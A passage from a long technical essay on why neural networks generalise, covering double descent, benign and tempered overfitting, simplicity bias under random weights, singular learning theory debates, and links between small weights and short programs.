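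| Parameters per example, $\gamma$ | Bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared length of the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The peak comes from the variance. Near $\gamma=1$ the model has just enough weights to fit the data and almost no choice between fits. Some combination of features barely varies across the training examples, and the model needs a huge weight on it to fit the noise. Similarly, if a line passes through two points 0.01 apart horizontally and noise has raised one of them by 0.1, the slope is off by 10 and predictions far from the two points are badly wrong.

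Extra features provide more ways to fit the same noise. The minimum-norm solution spreads the fit across all the features, so the weights shrink and the variance falls. But the bias grows, because the learned weights must be a combination of the $n$ training inputs. These span only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the $p$ dimensions, so the model misses the rest of the signal. With ten parameters per example, its error is already close to 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

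In this example, the second descent lowers the error only to about 3.5, at $\gamma\approx 1.8$, and any model with fewer than 0.77 parameters per example does better. Zhao likewise warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. The formula explains why the error peaks and then falls, but gives no reason to prefer a very large model.

The formula also implies that more data can increase the error. With 1,000 features, the excess error is 3.5 with 500 examples, rises to 10.5 with 909, and falls to 1 with 2,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect, and *Deep Double Descent* reports that even quadrupling the training set can make some deep networks worse.

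Large models can have the lowest error when the data have more structure. Hastie and colleagues considered targets that depend partly on features the model lacks. Adding features then reduces the bias at first, and the error can be lowest above the threshold, although it rises again at very large $\gamma$. In another case, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, so each additional feature provides more information about them. The error can then keep falling beyond the threshold and be lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters, as people often observe with neural networks.

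Whether exact fitting is a good idea also depends on the data. When all features are independent with equal variance, ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, does better than an exact fit at every $\gamma$ if the penalty is well tuned. If the target depends on missing features, ridge regression can have its lowest error near $\gamma=1$, where unpenalised regression has its highest. In the model with hidden quantities, by contrast, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are many more parameters than examples.

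### When fitting noise does almost no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when minimum-norm regression can absorb all the noise in its training labels and still predict almost optimally. The answer depends on how the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. Two effective ranks describe the directions left after removing the $k$ strongest:

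$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ equal directions remain, both ranks equal $m$, and if a few directions dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. As long as $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the noise adds an excess error of

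$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

up to constant factors. Bartlett and colleagues call the inputs benign if $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero as $n$ grows. In words, the inputs must vary strongly in far fewer than $n$ directions and weakly in far more than $n$. The strong directions let the model learn the signal, while the many weak ones give it somewhere to hide the noise. The condition on $r_0$ keeps the total variance small enough for the signal to survive.

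Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Then $k^*=10$ and $R_{k^*}$ is a million, so the noise term is about 1% of $\sigma^2$, and the ratio $r_0/n$ is 0.02. Each training input's component in the weak directions is nearly perpendicular to all the others, and the model fits an example's noise by adding weight along that component. A new input's component barely overlaps with those of the training inputs, so the 1,000 fitted errors together typically shift its prediction by only about 3% of the size of the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stores noise in much the same way.

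The conditions also show what was wrong with the earlier example. When all directions have equal variance, $r_0=p$, so $p$ would have to be much larger than $n$ to hide the noise and much smaller than $n$ to keep the signal.

How many kinds of input make overfitting benign depends on the setting. For infinite-dimensional inputs whose variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}(\ln(k+1))^{-\beta}$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. It is benign for many more patterns of variance when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than $n$. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers other measures of the size of the weights and finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can behave very differently.

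Bartlett and colleagues did not claim that their theorem covers deep networks. It doesn't directly apply even to very wide networks that behave as if they were linear in their weights, because it assumes a kind of independence between input components that those networks' features lack. The theorem proves that harmless interpolation is possible and gives a mechanism for it, but someone would still have to show that this mechanism operates in trained networks.

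### A polynomial of degree 150

Wilson's own example is easier to follow. He fits a curve $f(x)=\sum_{j=0}^{150} w_jx^j$ by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_{j=0}^{150}c^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad c>1.$$

The penalty is larger for weights on higher powers. With $c=2$, for instance, the penalty for a weight on $x^{10}$ is 1,024 times the penalty for the same weight on the constant term. Wilson also penalises misfit so heavily that the curve has to pass almost exactly through the data. If the points lie on a straight line, that line is the curve with the smallest penalty on its weights that still fits them. The polynomial uses higher powers to fit more complicated data, and with enough of them it can fit pure noise.

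In a smaller experiment, Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 on three regression problems. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others on every problem and at every training set size. Wilson argues that a well-known textbook recommends an intermediate degree only because it penalises all powers equally. In a related example from the Windows on Theory blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019), gradient descent fits a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and stays close to the true curve.

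Wilson's polynomial shows that a model able to memorise noise can still generalise well if it is biased towards simple curves. The random-label experiments looked paradoxical because such a model was assumed to generalise badly, so the example is a good answer to the paradox. But Wilson added the bias by hand, as a penalty that standard neural network training doesn't include, so the example leaves open whether networks have a simplicity bias.

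Wilson also uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues. He applies it to a model that can fit noise but still generalises well on structured data, whereas they require the model to have fitted noise with almost no loss of accuracy on new data. One of his examples meets only the looser definition. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian relative of kernel methods, fitted CIFAR-10 with no training error after he altered some of the labels. It generalised reasonably well, but steadily worse as he altered more of them.

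### What fitting noise costs real networks

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argued that this intermediate behaviour, which they call tempered overfitting, is typical of networks. They classify learning methods by their error as the training set grows without limit. Benign methods approach the best possible error, while catastrophic ones end up no better than guessing, or with infinite error in regression. Tempered methods fall in between, settling at a finite error above the best possible. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is tempered. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, it will misclassify about 10% of new inputs, however many examples it has.

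They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into animals and vehicles, flipped some of the training labels, and trained a residual network until it fit every training label. More data did not remove the effect of the flipped labels. In their classification tests, each extra percentage point of flipped labels seemed eventually to add about a point of test error. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, networks that fit a few wrong labels failed to learn it perfectly.

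Early stopping changed the result. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, residual networks came close to benign behaviour as the training set grew, provided training stopped at the best moment. In a synthetic regression task, a network reached nearly optimal test error early in training, but the error rose as the network began to fit the noise.

These findings don't contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the inputs keep more dimensions than there are examples as the training set grows. Mallinar and colleagues kept the task fixed and added data, which is closer to what happens when somebody collects more photographs. In their analysis of kernel regression, which also uses a fixed task, all three behaviours can occur. They note that their datasets were at most moderate in size, and that networks might overfit benignly on other tasks.

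The best-known theory of benign overfitting therefore explains a stronger result than networks trained to interpolation usually show. Their overfitting is usually tempered, meaning that fitting the noise does a moderate amount of damage. This still needs an explanation, because classical theory would predict catastrophic overfitting, but a model in which noise does no harm can't account for the damage.

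### One curve with several causes

Known examples of double descent outside deep learning also differ more than their curves suggest. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training label in each. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so once Belkin and colleagues reached the largest tree, they added parameters by averaging the predictions of more and more trees. The horizontal axis of their plot therefore showed first larger trees, then more trees. Test error peaked at the switch, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

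Curth and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm linear regression with $p>n$ features is equivalent to two steps. The first reduces the features to $n$ combinations without using the labels, and the second fits $n$ weights by ordinary least squares. Adding features beyond $n$ improves the combinations but doesn't increase the number of fitted weights. Linear regression therefore has two numbers to vary, the number of fitted weights and the number of extra features, although it seems to have only one. When they varied the two separately, test error followed a U in the number of fitted weights and only fell as they added extra features. They could also produce several peaks in test error, or a second descent in models that never fit the training data exactly.

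They then proposed a measure of complexity that applies to all three methods, the effective number of parameters. Each method predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(x)y_i$, and its effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i s_i(x)^2$ over new inputs $x$. For a method that averages the $k$ nearest neighbours, this equals $n/k$. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

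This removes the conflict with classical statistics, but it explains less than it seems to. If the $s_i(x)$ are fixed, the variance of a prediction due to label noise is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$, so the measure is just the variance on a different scale. In the linear example above, the measure falls from $10n$ at $\gamma=1.1$ to $n$ at $\gamma=2$, in proportion to the variance in the table.

Curth and colleagues left deep networks to later work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks don't necessarily make more complex predictions on new inputs. This supports Wilson's view that double descent is compatible with older theory.

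The mechanism Wilson proposes has less support. Following *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), he explains the second descent by effective dimensionality, $\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are here the curvatures of the loss in different directions and $\alpha$ is a constant. This roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the weights. He reports that it rises up to the threshold and then falls, both for a residual network on CIFAR-100 and for a linear model. But Curth and colleagues had already objected that in linear regression it does not fall once $p>n$. The algebra supports their objection if the features keep a fixed scale, because adding a feature then cannot reduce any of the nonzero curvatures. A decrease in a linear model must come from something else, such as a change in the scale of the features.

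Averaging trees and minimum-norm regression can produce the same curve for different reasons, so the curve alone can't show which mechanism operates in a neural network. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) argues that linear models simple enough to analyse easily do not show all the features of double descent. It also argues that the usual split into bias and variance is too coarse to explain the peak fully, because modern training has several sources of randomness and each causes its own variation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but says a complete theoretical account is still elusive.

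Wilson agrees that the implicit preferences of a neural network differ from the penalty in his polynomial, but replies that both are soft inductive biases, that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds reflect both, and that implicit preferences also occur in linear models. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that these phenomena contradict all established theory, since one simple counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It doesn't fully explain neural networks, because many different mechanisms count as soft inductive biases.

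Besides representation learning and mode connectivity, Wilson thinks deep learning is still distinctive in the range of problems that one kind of network can handle. Engineers used to choose different architectures for images, text and tables, but now use transformers for nearly everything. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of measurements about as well as some models built for forecasting, without further training. Wilson considers this flexibility unprecedented. His polynomial can't reproduce it because its features are fixed powers of $x$. Minimum-norm regression also uses fixed features, and Hastie and colleagues warned that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves.

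## Whether networks prefer simple functions, and why

The argument for a basic theory begins with the claim that trained networks favour simple functions. Wilson's polynomial does not settle whether they do. The most direct evidence comes from untrained networks with random weights.

### Drawing weights at random

The parameter–function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function those weights compute. Many settings give the same function, and one function may have far more settings than another. To find out which functions have the most, researchers draw the weights at random, as they would at the start of training, record the resulting function, and repeat. The share of draws that give a function $f$ estimates its probability $P(f)$.

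Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in 2018 for functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, listing its answers in a fixed order, and there are about $3\times10^{38}$ such functions. Mingard and colleagues later drew 100 million settings of the weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in $10^{22}$. But with ordinary starting weights, a few simple functions came up over and over.

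As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general, both groups used a Lempel–Ziv measure, related to the methods behind zip files. The calculation goes through the 128 bits in order and counts the patterns that have not occurred earlier in the string. A string of zeros scores very low and a string of coin flips scores high. Other measures gave similar results. Writing $K(f)$ for the score, the 2018 study found

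$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on a function's probability. The relation is only an upper limit, so complicated functions cannot be common, but some simple ones may still be rare. For ReLU networks, the choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference.

A preference for individual simple functions may still not be enough, because complicated functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability $2^{-aK}$, together they have probability proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. With $a=1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. With $a=0.8$, the functions of a given complexity are together about a million times more likely than those 100 bits simpler,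 even though each simple function is far more likely than each complicated one.

### What happens when the preference is weaker

Mingard and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, which let them vary the strength of the preference. They did this by changing $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the Gaussian from which they drew the starting weights. When $\sigma_w$ is large enough, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

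At $\sigma_w=1$ the network behaved much like a ReLU network, and the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At $\sigma_w=8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but complicated functions so outnumbered simple ones that most random draws were complicated.

The group then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the $\sigma_w=1$ network did far better than guessing and significantly better than the $\sigma_w=8$ network. Both did badly when the target was very complex. Across 1,000 runs from different starting weights, the function the $\sigma_w=1$ network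 found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ network typically found functions more complex than the target.

In another test, the group restricted the class of functions, much as classical theory advises. They trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a cap. All the learners did best when the cap equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the cap further made a random learner steadily worse, as classical theory predicts, but hardly affected the $\sigma_w=1$ network, because it rarely found the complicated functions that the higher cap allowed. This is the kind of soft preference that Wilson describes, and the network showed it without an added penalty.

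In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its total probability under random weights, which depends only on the architecture, by the chance that a function at that level fits the training set, which depends only on the task. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this is one in 850 for a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, but 60% for one that is wrong on a single input. The predictions captured the main trends for both networks, on several targets and with training sets of different sizes. The method assumes that gradient descent finds functions about as often as random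 sampling would, which needs separate evidence.

These experiments are the best evidence for the first step, because the researchers changed the preference and saw the test error change with it. But they don't show which kind of simplicity matters. A chaotic network is also more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the poor results at $\sigma_w=8$ could come from a loss of smoothness as much as from a weaker preference for short descriptions.

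### How much carries over to images

Because nobody can list a network's answers to every possible image, Mingard and colleagues measured complexity on images with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between predicted classes lie around the data. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until training accuracy reached 100%. Widening the spread of the starting weights or adding layers pushed the networks further into the chaotic range, and test error rose. On MNIST, a wider spread also made random networks much more likely to compute complicated functions.

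They also made the MNIST target more complex by giving 25% or 50% of the images wrong labels. As in the Boolean experiments, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity did much better on the clean labels, and their advantage shrank as the labels got noisier.

This match is qualitative because the group could not calculate the chance that functions of a given complexity fit the images, so it could not repeat the prediction that worked for Boolean functions. The critical sample ratio is also closer to a measure of smoothness than of program length.

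In the preprint, the group wrote that the full question of why deep networks generalise so well was still open, and that its methods were unlikely to explain the effects of tuning or of learned features. It did not rule out that SGD adds useful biases of its own. The group found no way to make the preference for simplicity much stronger than in ordinary networks, so it could test only the effect of weakening it. It also expected that much of the progress in large language models comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

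### A limit that almost every model obeys

Part of the preference has a short mathematical explanation. Suppose a program of $c$ bits describes the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Anyone with this program could in principle calculate $P(f)$ for every function and give each one a codeword of about $\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}$ bits, with the shortest codewords for the most probable functions. The program and the codeword together describe $f$, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most $c+\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}$, apart from a small constant. Rearranging gives

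$$P(f) \le 2^{\,c-K(f)}.$$

This inequality has the same form as the measured relation, with $a=1$. It holds for anything a short program can describe, including a polynomial with random coefficients and the network at $\sigma_w=8$, so it can't explain why some of these generalise and others don't. It prevents complicated functions from being common. But good generalisation on simple tasks also requires simple functions to be common, and the inequality doesn't imply that they are.

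The inequality is also weak for small problems. A Boolean function of seven inputs can be described in little more than 128 bits, and a program that describes a ten-layer network could easily be longer than that. The limit on each function's probability would then exceed 1. The experimental results are stronger than the theorem guarantees, so a full explanation has to use some fact specific to networks.

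### Singular learning theory

One candidate is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It concerns Bayesian learners, which start with a prior distribution over weights and assign more probability to settings that predict the data well. In a regular statistical model, different parameters give different predictions, and the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl, curving upward in every direction. Neural networks are singular because all the weight settings along a curve or surface can compute the same function.

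The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The weights whose expected loss on new data is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible occupy a volume that shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, ignoring logarithms. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, these weights fill a small ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda=d/2$. A smaller $\lambda$ means more weights do nearly as well as the best.

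Take two weights between 0 and 1 and the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form two edges of a square. The area in which the loss is below $\varepsilon$ is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right),$$

which gives $\lambda=\frac12$. The regular loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has a single best setting, and the corresponding area is a quarter of a disc, $\pi\varepsilon/4$, which gives $\lambda=1$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the first area is 0.0079 and the second is 10,000 times smaller.

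The Bayesian free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the training data in advance. For $n$ examples it is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss of the best weights. The second term appears because, after $n$ examples, only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best still count for much. These make up a share of about $n^{-\lambda}$ of the prior, and minus the logarithm of that share is $\lambda\ln n$. One more example raises this term by about $\lambda/n$, which is also the expected excess error of the Bayesian prediction, measured in the same logarithmic loss.

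By this formula, a regular model with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have an excess error of about 10, which is useless. A singular model of the same size with $\lambda=1{,}000$ would have an excess error of 0.02. A large number of parameters alone is therefore no reason to expect a Bayesian model to overfit.

The formula also describes a trade-off between groups of weights. Suppose group A has an average loss 0.001 lower than group B, but a $\lambda$ higher by 5. The Bayesian learner favours B until $0.001n$ exceeds $5\ln n$, at about 54,500 examples, then switches to A. If a low $\lambda$ corresponds to a simple function, the learner starts with simple functions and moves to more complicated ones only once there are enough data to justify them.

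### Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who has worked on generalisation with Mingard and Louis, objects to the "if" in that last sentence. He argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter–function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so we can't use them to work out which functions a particular learner favours. The coefficient $\lambda$ measures degeneracy, meaning how freely the weights can move without changing the function, and a more degenerate function need not be simpler.

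Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that can represent any polynomial of degree four. He gave it a single training point and argued that it would favour a complicated polynomial over the simplest one that fits, because more directions in the space of weights leave the complicated one unchanged. One defender of the theory wasn't sure that Skalse had ranked the two polynomials correctly, but agreed that somebody could build a model with this property.

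A model with one weight is enough to show it. Let

$$f_w(x) = x^4 + w^2\,(1-x^4).$$

At $w=0$ the function is $x^4$, and at $w=\pm1$ it is the constant 1. Near $w=0$ the function changes with the square of $w$, so the squared error relative to $x^4$ rises as $w^4$ and $\lambda=\frac14$. Near $w=\pm1$ the squared error relative to the constant rises as the square of the distance from those points, so $\lambda=\frac12$. The weights that change the multiplier $w^2$ by less than 0.0001 cover a length of 0.02 around zero and a total of 0.0002 around the other two points. A uniform prior therefore puts 100 times as much probability near $x^4$ as near the constant. Swapping $x^4$ and 1 in the formula reverses this preference, and all of Watanabe's theorems still hold.

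Defenders reply that neural networks are not arbitrary models. One of them argued that every parameter setting in Skalse's polynomial has the same kinds of symmetry, whereas simple functions in a network have extra ones. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces joined at bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can then change without affecting the function until that position reaches the next bend. A function with fewer bends gives the weights more of this freedom.

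Another reply used spare units. Suppose a network with one input has four hidden units, but three are enough to compute the target. The spare unit has an input weight, an offset and an output weight. The network can fit the target by setting that output weight to zero, and the other two parameters can then take any values. In a regular model these three parameters would add $\frac32$ to $\lambda$, but here they add at most $\frac12$. Functions that a narrower network can compute therefore have a lower $\lambda$ than they would in a regular model of the same size.

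Skalse accepts that low $\lambda$ probably does go with simple functions in neural networks. But he argues that this is a fact about their parameter–function map that someone has to establish separately, and that once it is established, the rest of the theory is no longer needed to explain generalisation. He still expects the theory to be useful for sudden changes during training. The two sides agree that this fact still has to be established, but disagree on how much credit the theory deserves without it. The spare-unit argument starts to establish it by deriving a preference for small networks from the architecture itself.

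### Whether the theory covers ordinary training

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Lawrence Chan's *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up to his review. Chan had written that a theory of why SGD on overparameterised networks generalises was far from established. A commenter asked whether singular learning theory had already provided one. On this view, simpler functions need fewer parameters to specify them, so they occupy more volume in parameter space and SGD finds them first. Training is then in effect a search for short descriptions.

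Even people sympathetic to the theory thought this went too far. One answered that the theory shows how Bayesian learning with very large models can avoid generalising badly, and that knowing this earlier would have saved theorists years of confusion. But showing that generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens, and SGD is not Bayesian learning. The same person expected later work to show that the Bayesian probabilities of different regions largely determine where SGD goes, but acknowledged that this work had still to be done. Another pointed out that the theory shows a network's prior strongly favours some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

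A third commenter objected that the theory describes the limit of unlimited data, which is the opposite of having more parameters than examples. A defender replied that the theory involves infinity only in the way that any theory about averages does. Much of the mathematics relates the loss on a finite sample to the expected loss, and physicists and statisticians routinely apply approximations of this type to finite problems. The defender added that one has to test by experiment whether an approximation is good enough in a given case.

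That narrowed the disagreement to the terms that the formula for $F_n$ leaves out. These become negligible as $n$ grows with the model fixed, but they can be huge in a large network. Suppose two groups of weights have the same shape in a million dimensions, but one is half as wide in every direction. The narrower group's free energy is higher by about 693,000, whatever $n$ is. By comparison, a difference of 1,000 in $\lambda$ contributes only about 11,000 when $n$ is 50,000. The critic guessed that large networks already generalise correctly at sample sizes where the omitted terms are still larger, but had no published proof. The critic also doubted that experimental measurements of $\lambda$ are always close to its true value.

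On the evidence so far, the objection about overparameterisation is open, and the objection about SGD stands by the defenders' own account.

### Learning as a search for programs

Other researchers start from an ideal learner and ask whether networks approximate it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each hypothesis the probability that a universal computer would produce it when fed random bits, then discarding the hypotheses that disagree with the data. This method favours functions that short programs can compute, because a larger fraction of all programs compute them. Suppose the first $\ell$ bits of an $N$-bit program are enough to compute a function, and the machine ignores the rest. The remaining $N-\ell$ bits can take any values, so a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all $N$-bit programs start with those $\ell$ bits and compute that function. Solomonoff induction is provably optimal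 in certain senses, but no computer can carry it out.

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on mechanistic interpretability, suggested in a talk that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction with much less compute. In his account, weight settings correspond to programs, and simple functions have exponentially more settings because they leave more of the weights free. He stressed that this account was simplified and not rigorous. The claim that simple functions have exponentially more implementations is a theorem for universal computers, but for networks it is a conjecture supported by experiments on small problems. Networks have no instruction like the one that lets a computer stop reading and ignore the rest of its program, so their unused weights must take values that keep them from interfering.

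Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob raised a second problem, which is that training changes the weights in small steps. A parity function, for example, computes whether an odd number of the inputs in a chosen subset are 1. It has a short program, and linear algebra can usually identify the subset from slightly more examples than there are inputs. But two parity functions whose subsets differ by even one input agree on exactly half of all cases, so a nearly correct guess at the subset scores no better than a random one, and the gradient contains almost no information about which way to move. Vaintrob concluded that networks find the best solution reachable by small changes from their current weights, which may be far from the shortest. Bushnaq agreed, and called his own account a first approximation. Parity is also a direct counterexample to an unqualified version of the first step, because a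 simple function fits the data and training usually misses it.

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman looks for evidence inside trained networks. Program synthesis means constructing a program that explains some data, and he hypothesises that networks do this in a tractable form. His clearest case is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed at chance until much later in training, when it jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues had reported this effect in 2022 and called it grokking.

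Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed by examining the weights. The trained network represents each number $a$ as an angle $2\pi ka/113$, for a handful of whole numbers $k$. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using the standard formulas for the sum of two angles, and then scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

The cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and partly cancel at a wrong one. This structure was absent while the network was only memorising, and formed at about the time accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Removing parts of it confirmed that the network relies on it. Furman also cites a 2020 study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which Olah and colleagues traced how detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies combine into a detector for cars.

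These cases show that training can produce compact procedures, and that in one small task such a procedure accompanied generalisation. Furman himself says the evidence doesn't establish that this always happens or that there is a consistent bias towards simplicity, and doesn't explain why gradient descent would find such solutions efficiently. There is also a selection effect, because researchers can describe the parts of a network they can understand, and may fail to recognise the rest.

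In replies to readers, Furman also distinguished a simple function from a simple implementation. Two sets of weights can compute the same function, one by a compact method and the other by a tangled one. They have the same loss but different gradients, so training updates them differently. If he is right, a theory has to describe more than how simple the function is.

### Small weights and short programs

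In grokking, weight decay can make a network switch from memorising to generalising without any new data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026), a preprint from ETH Zurich, gives a possible reason. It proves that small weights correspond to short programs in one class of networks.

The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with a working memory that grows at each step. A looped network can run any program, whereas an ordinary network performs a fixed number of steps. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed precision $\delta$. For a function $f$ computed by such a network with weights $\theta$,

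$$\min_\theta \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the minimum is over all networks that compute $f$, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. With $p=2$, the numerator is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. Since a non-zero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights.

The proof works in both directions:

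- To turn a network into a program, remove the units that do nothing and list the $N$ or fewer remaining weights. Recording where each one goes takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the program has about $N\log_2 N$ bits.
- To turn a program into a network, store its bits in a large matrix that is mostly zeros, using the positions of the non-zero entries as the code. Each entry then carries roughly $\log_2 n$ bits of an $n$-bit program. A small fixed circuit reads the matrix, and another runs the program.

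The formula closely matches the construction only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix alone has about 375,000 at the size Musat chose for the proof. At a billion bits, the construction still has almost three times as many non-zero weights as the formula gives. Musat used language models extensively to help construct the proofs and reports checking every step, so independent verification would be valuable.

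Musat also proves that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the weights that minimise the training loss plus a well-chosen penalty on the weights compress the data about as well as the best program could. Musat does not analyse whether training gets anywhere near these weights, so the result supports the claim that networks with small weights are simple, but not yet the claim that ordinary training finds simple networks.

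A result by Musat counts against a direct link to random sampling. Musat considered looped networks that grow without limit, with every weight drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks drawn ever produce any output. So the preference that Mingard and colleagues measured in ordinary networks doesn't obviously extend to looped ones. Musat leaves open whether the distribution in the first case could still favour short programs in some other way.

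### Program length or circuit size

Several people in these debates think that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity for ordinary networks, because a short program can run for a very long time. If a program repeats a simple scrambling step a trillion times, a network without loops may need a trillion copies of that step, unless there is a shortcut. Without a shortcut, the function is still simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but no network that fits in a computer could compute it. It is complicated by circuit size, which is the number of elementary operations needed when every repetition counts. One commenter on Chan's post calls circuit size the correct meaning of simplicity here, and Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour small Boolean circuits or something close to them.

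Some theorems support this. According to Musat, Jacot proved in 2025 that the smallest weights with which a residual network can approximate a function are bounded above and below in terms of the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. Musat also cites work by Mingard and others on two-layer networks whose weights take only three values. For these networks, the matching measure of complexity is the size of a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs. The right measure therefore seems to depend on the architecture. Program length may suit looped networks, and perhaps language models that write out intermediate steps, since in theory both can run any program.

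Any account that relies on one universal measure of simplicity has trouble explaining differences between architectures. Convolutional networks generalise much better than fully connected ones on images, and a general preference for short programs does not explain why. One can describe the difference as a change of programming language, which alters every program's length by at most a fixed amount. With enough data that amount stops mattering, but with a limited training set it may determine which function counts as simplest. Skalse concedes that the sampling experiments show a bias towards simple functions under many measures of complexity but do not identify which measure networks follow.

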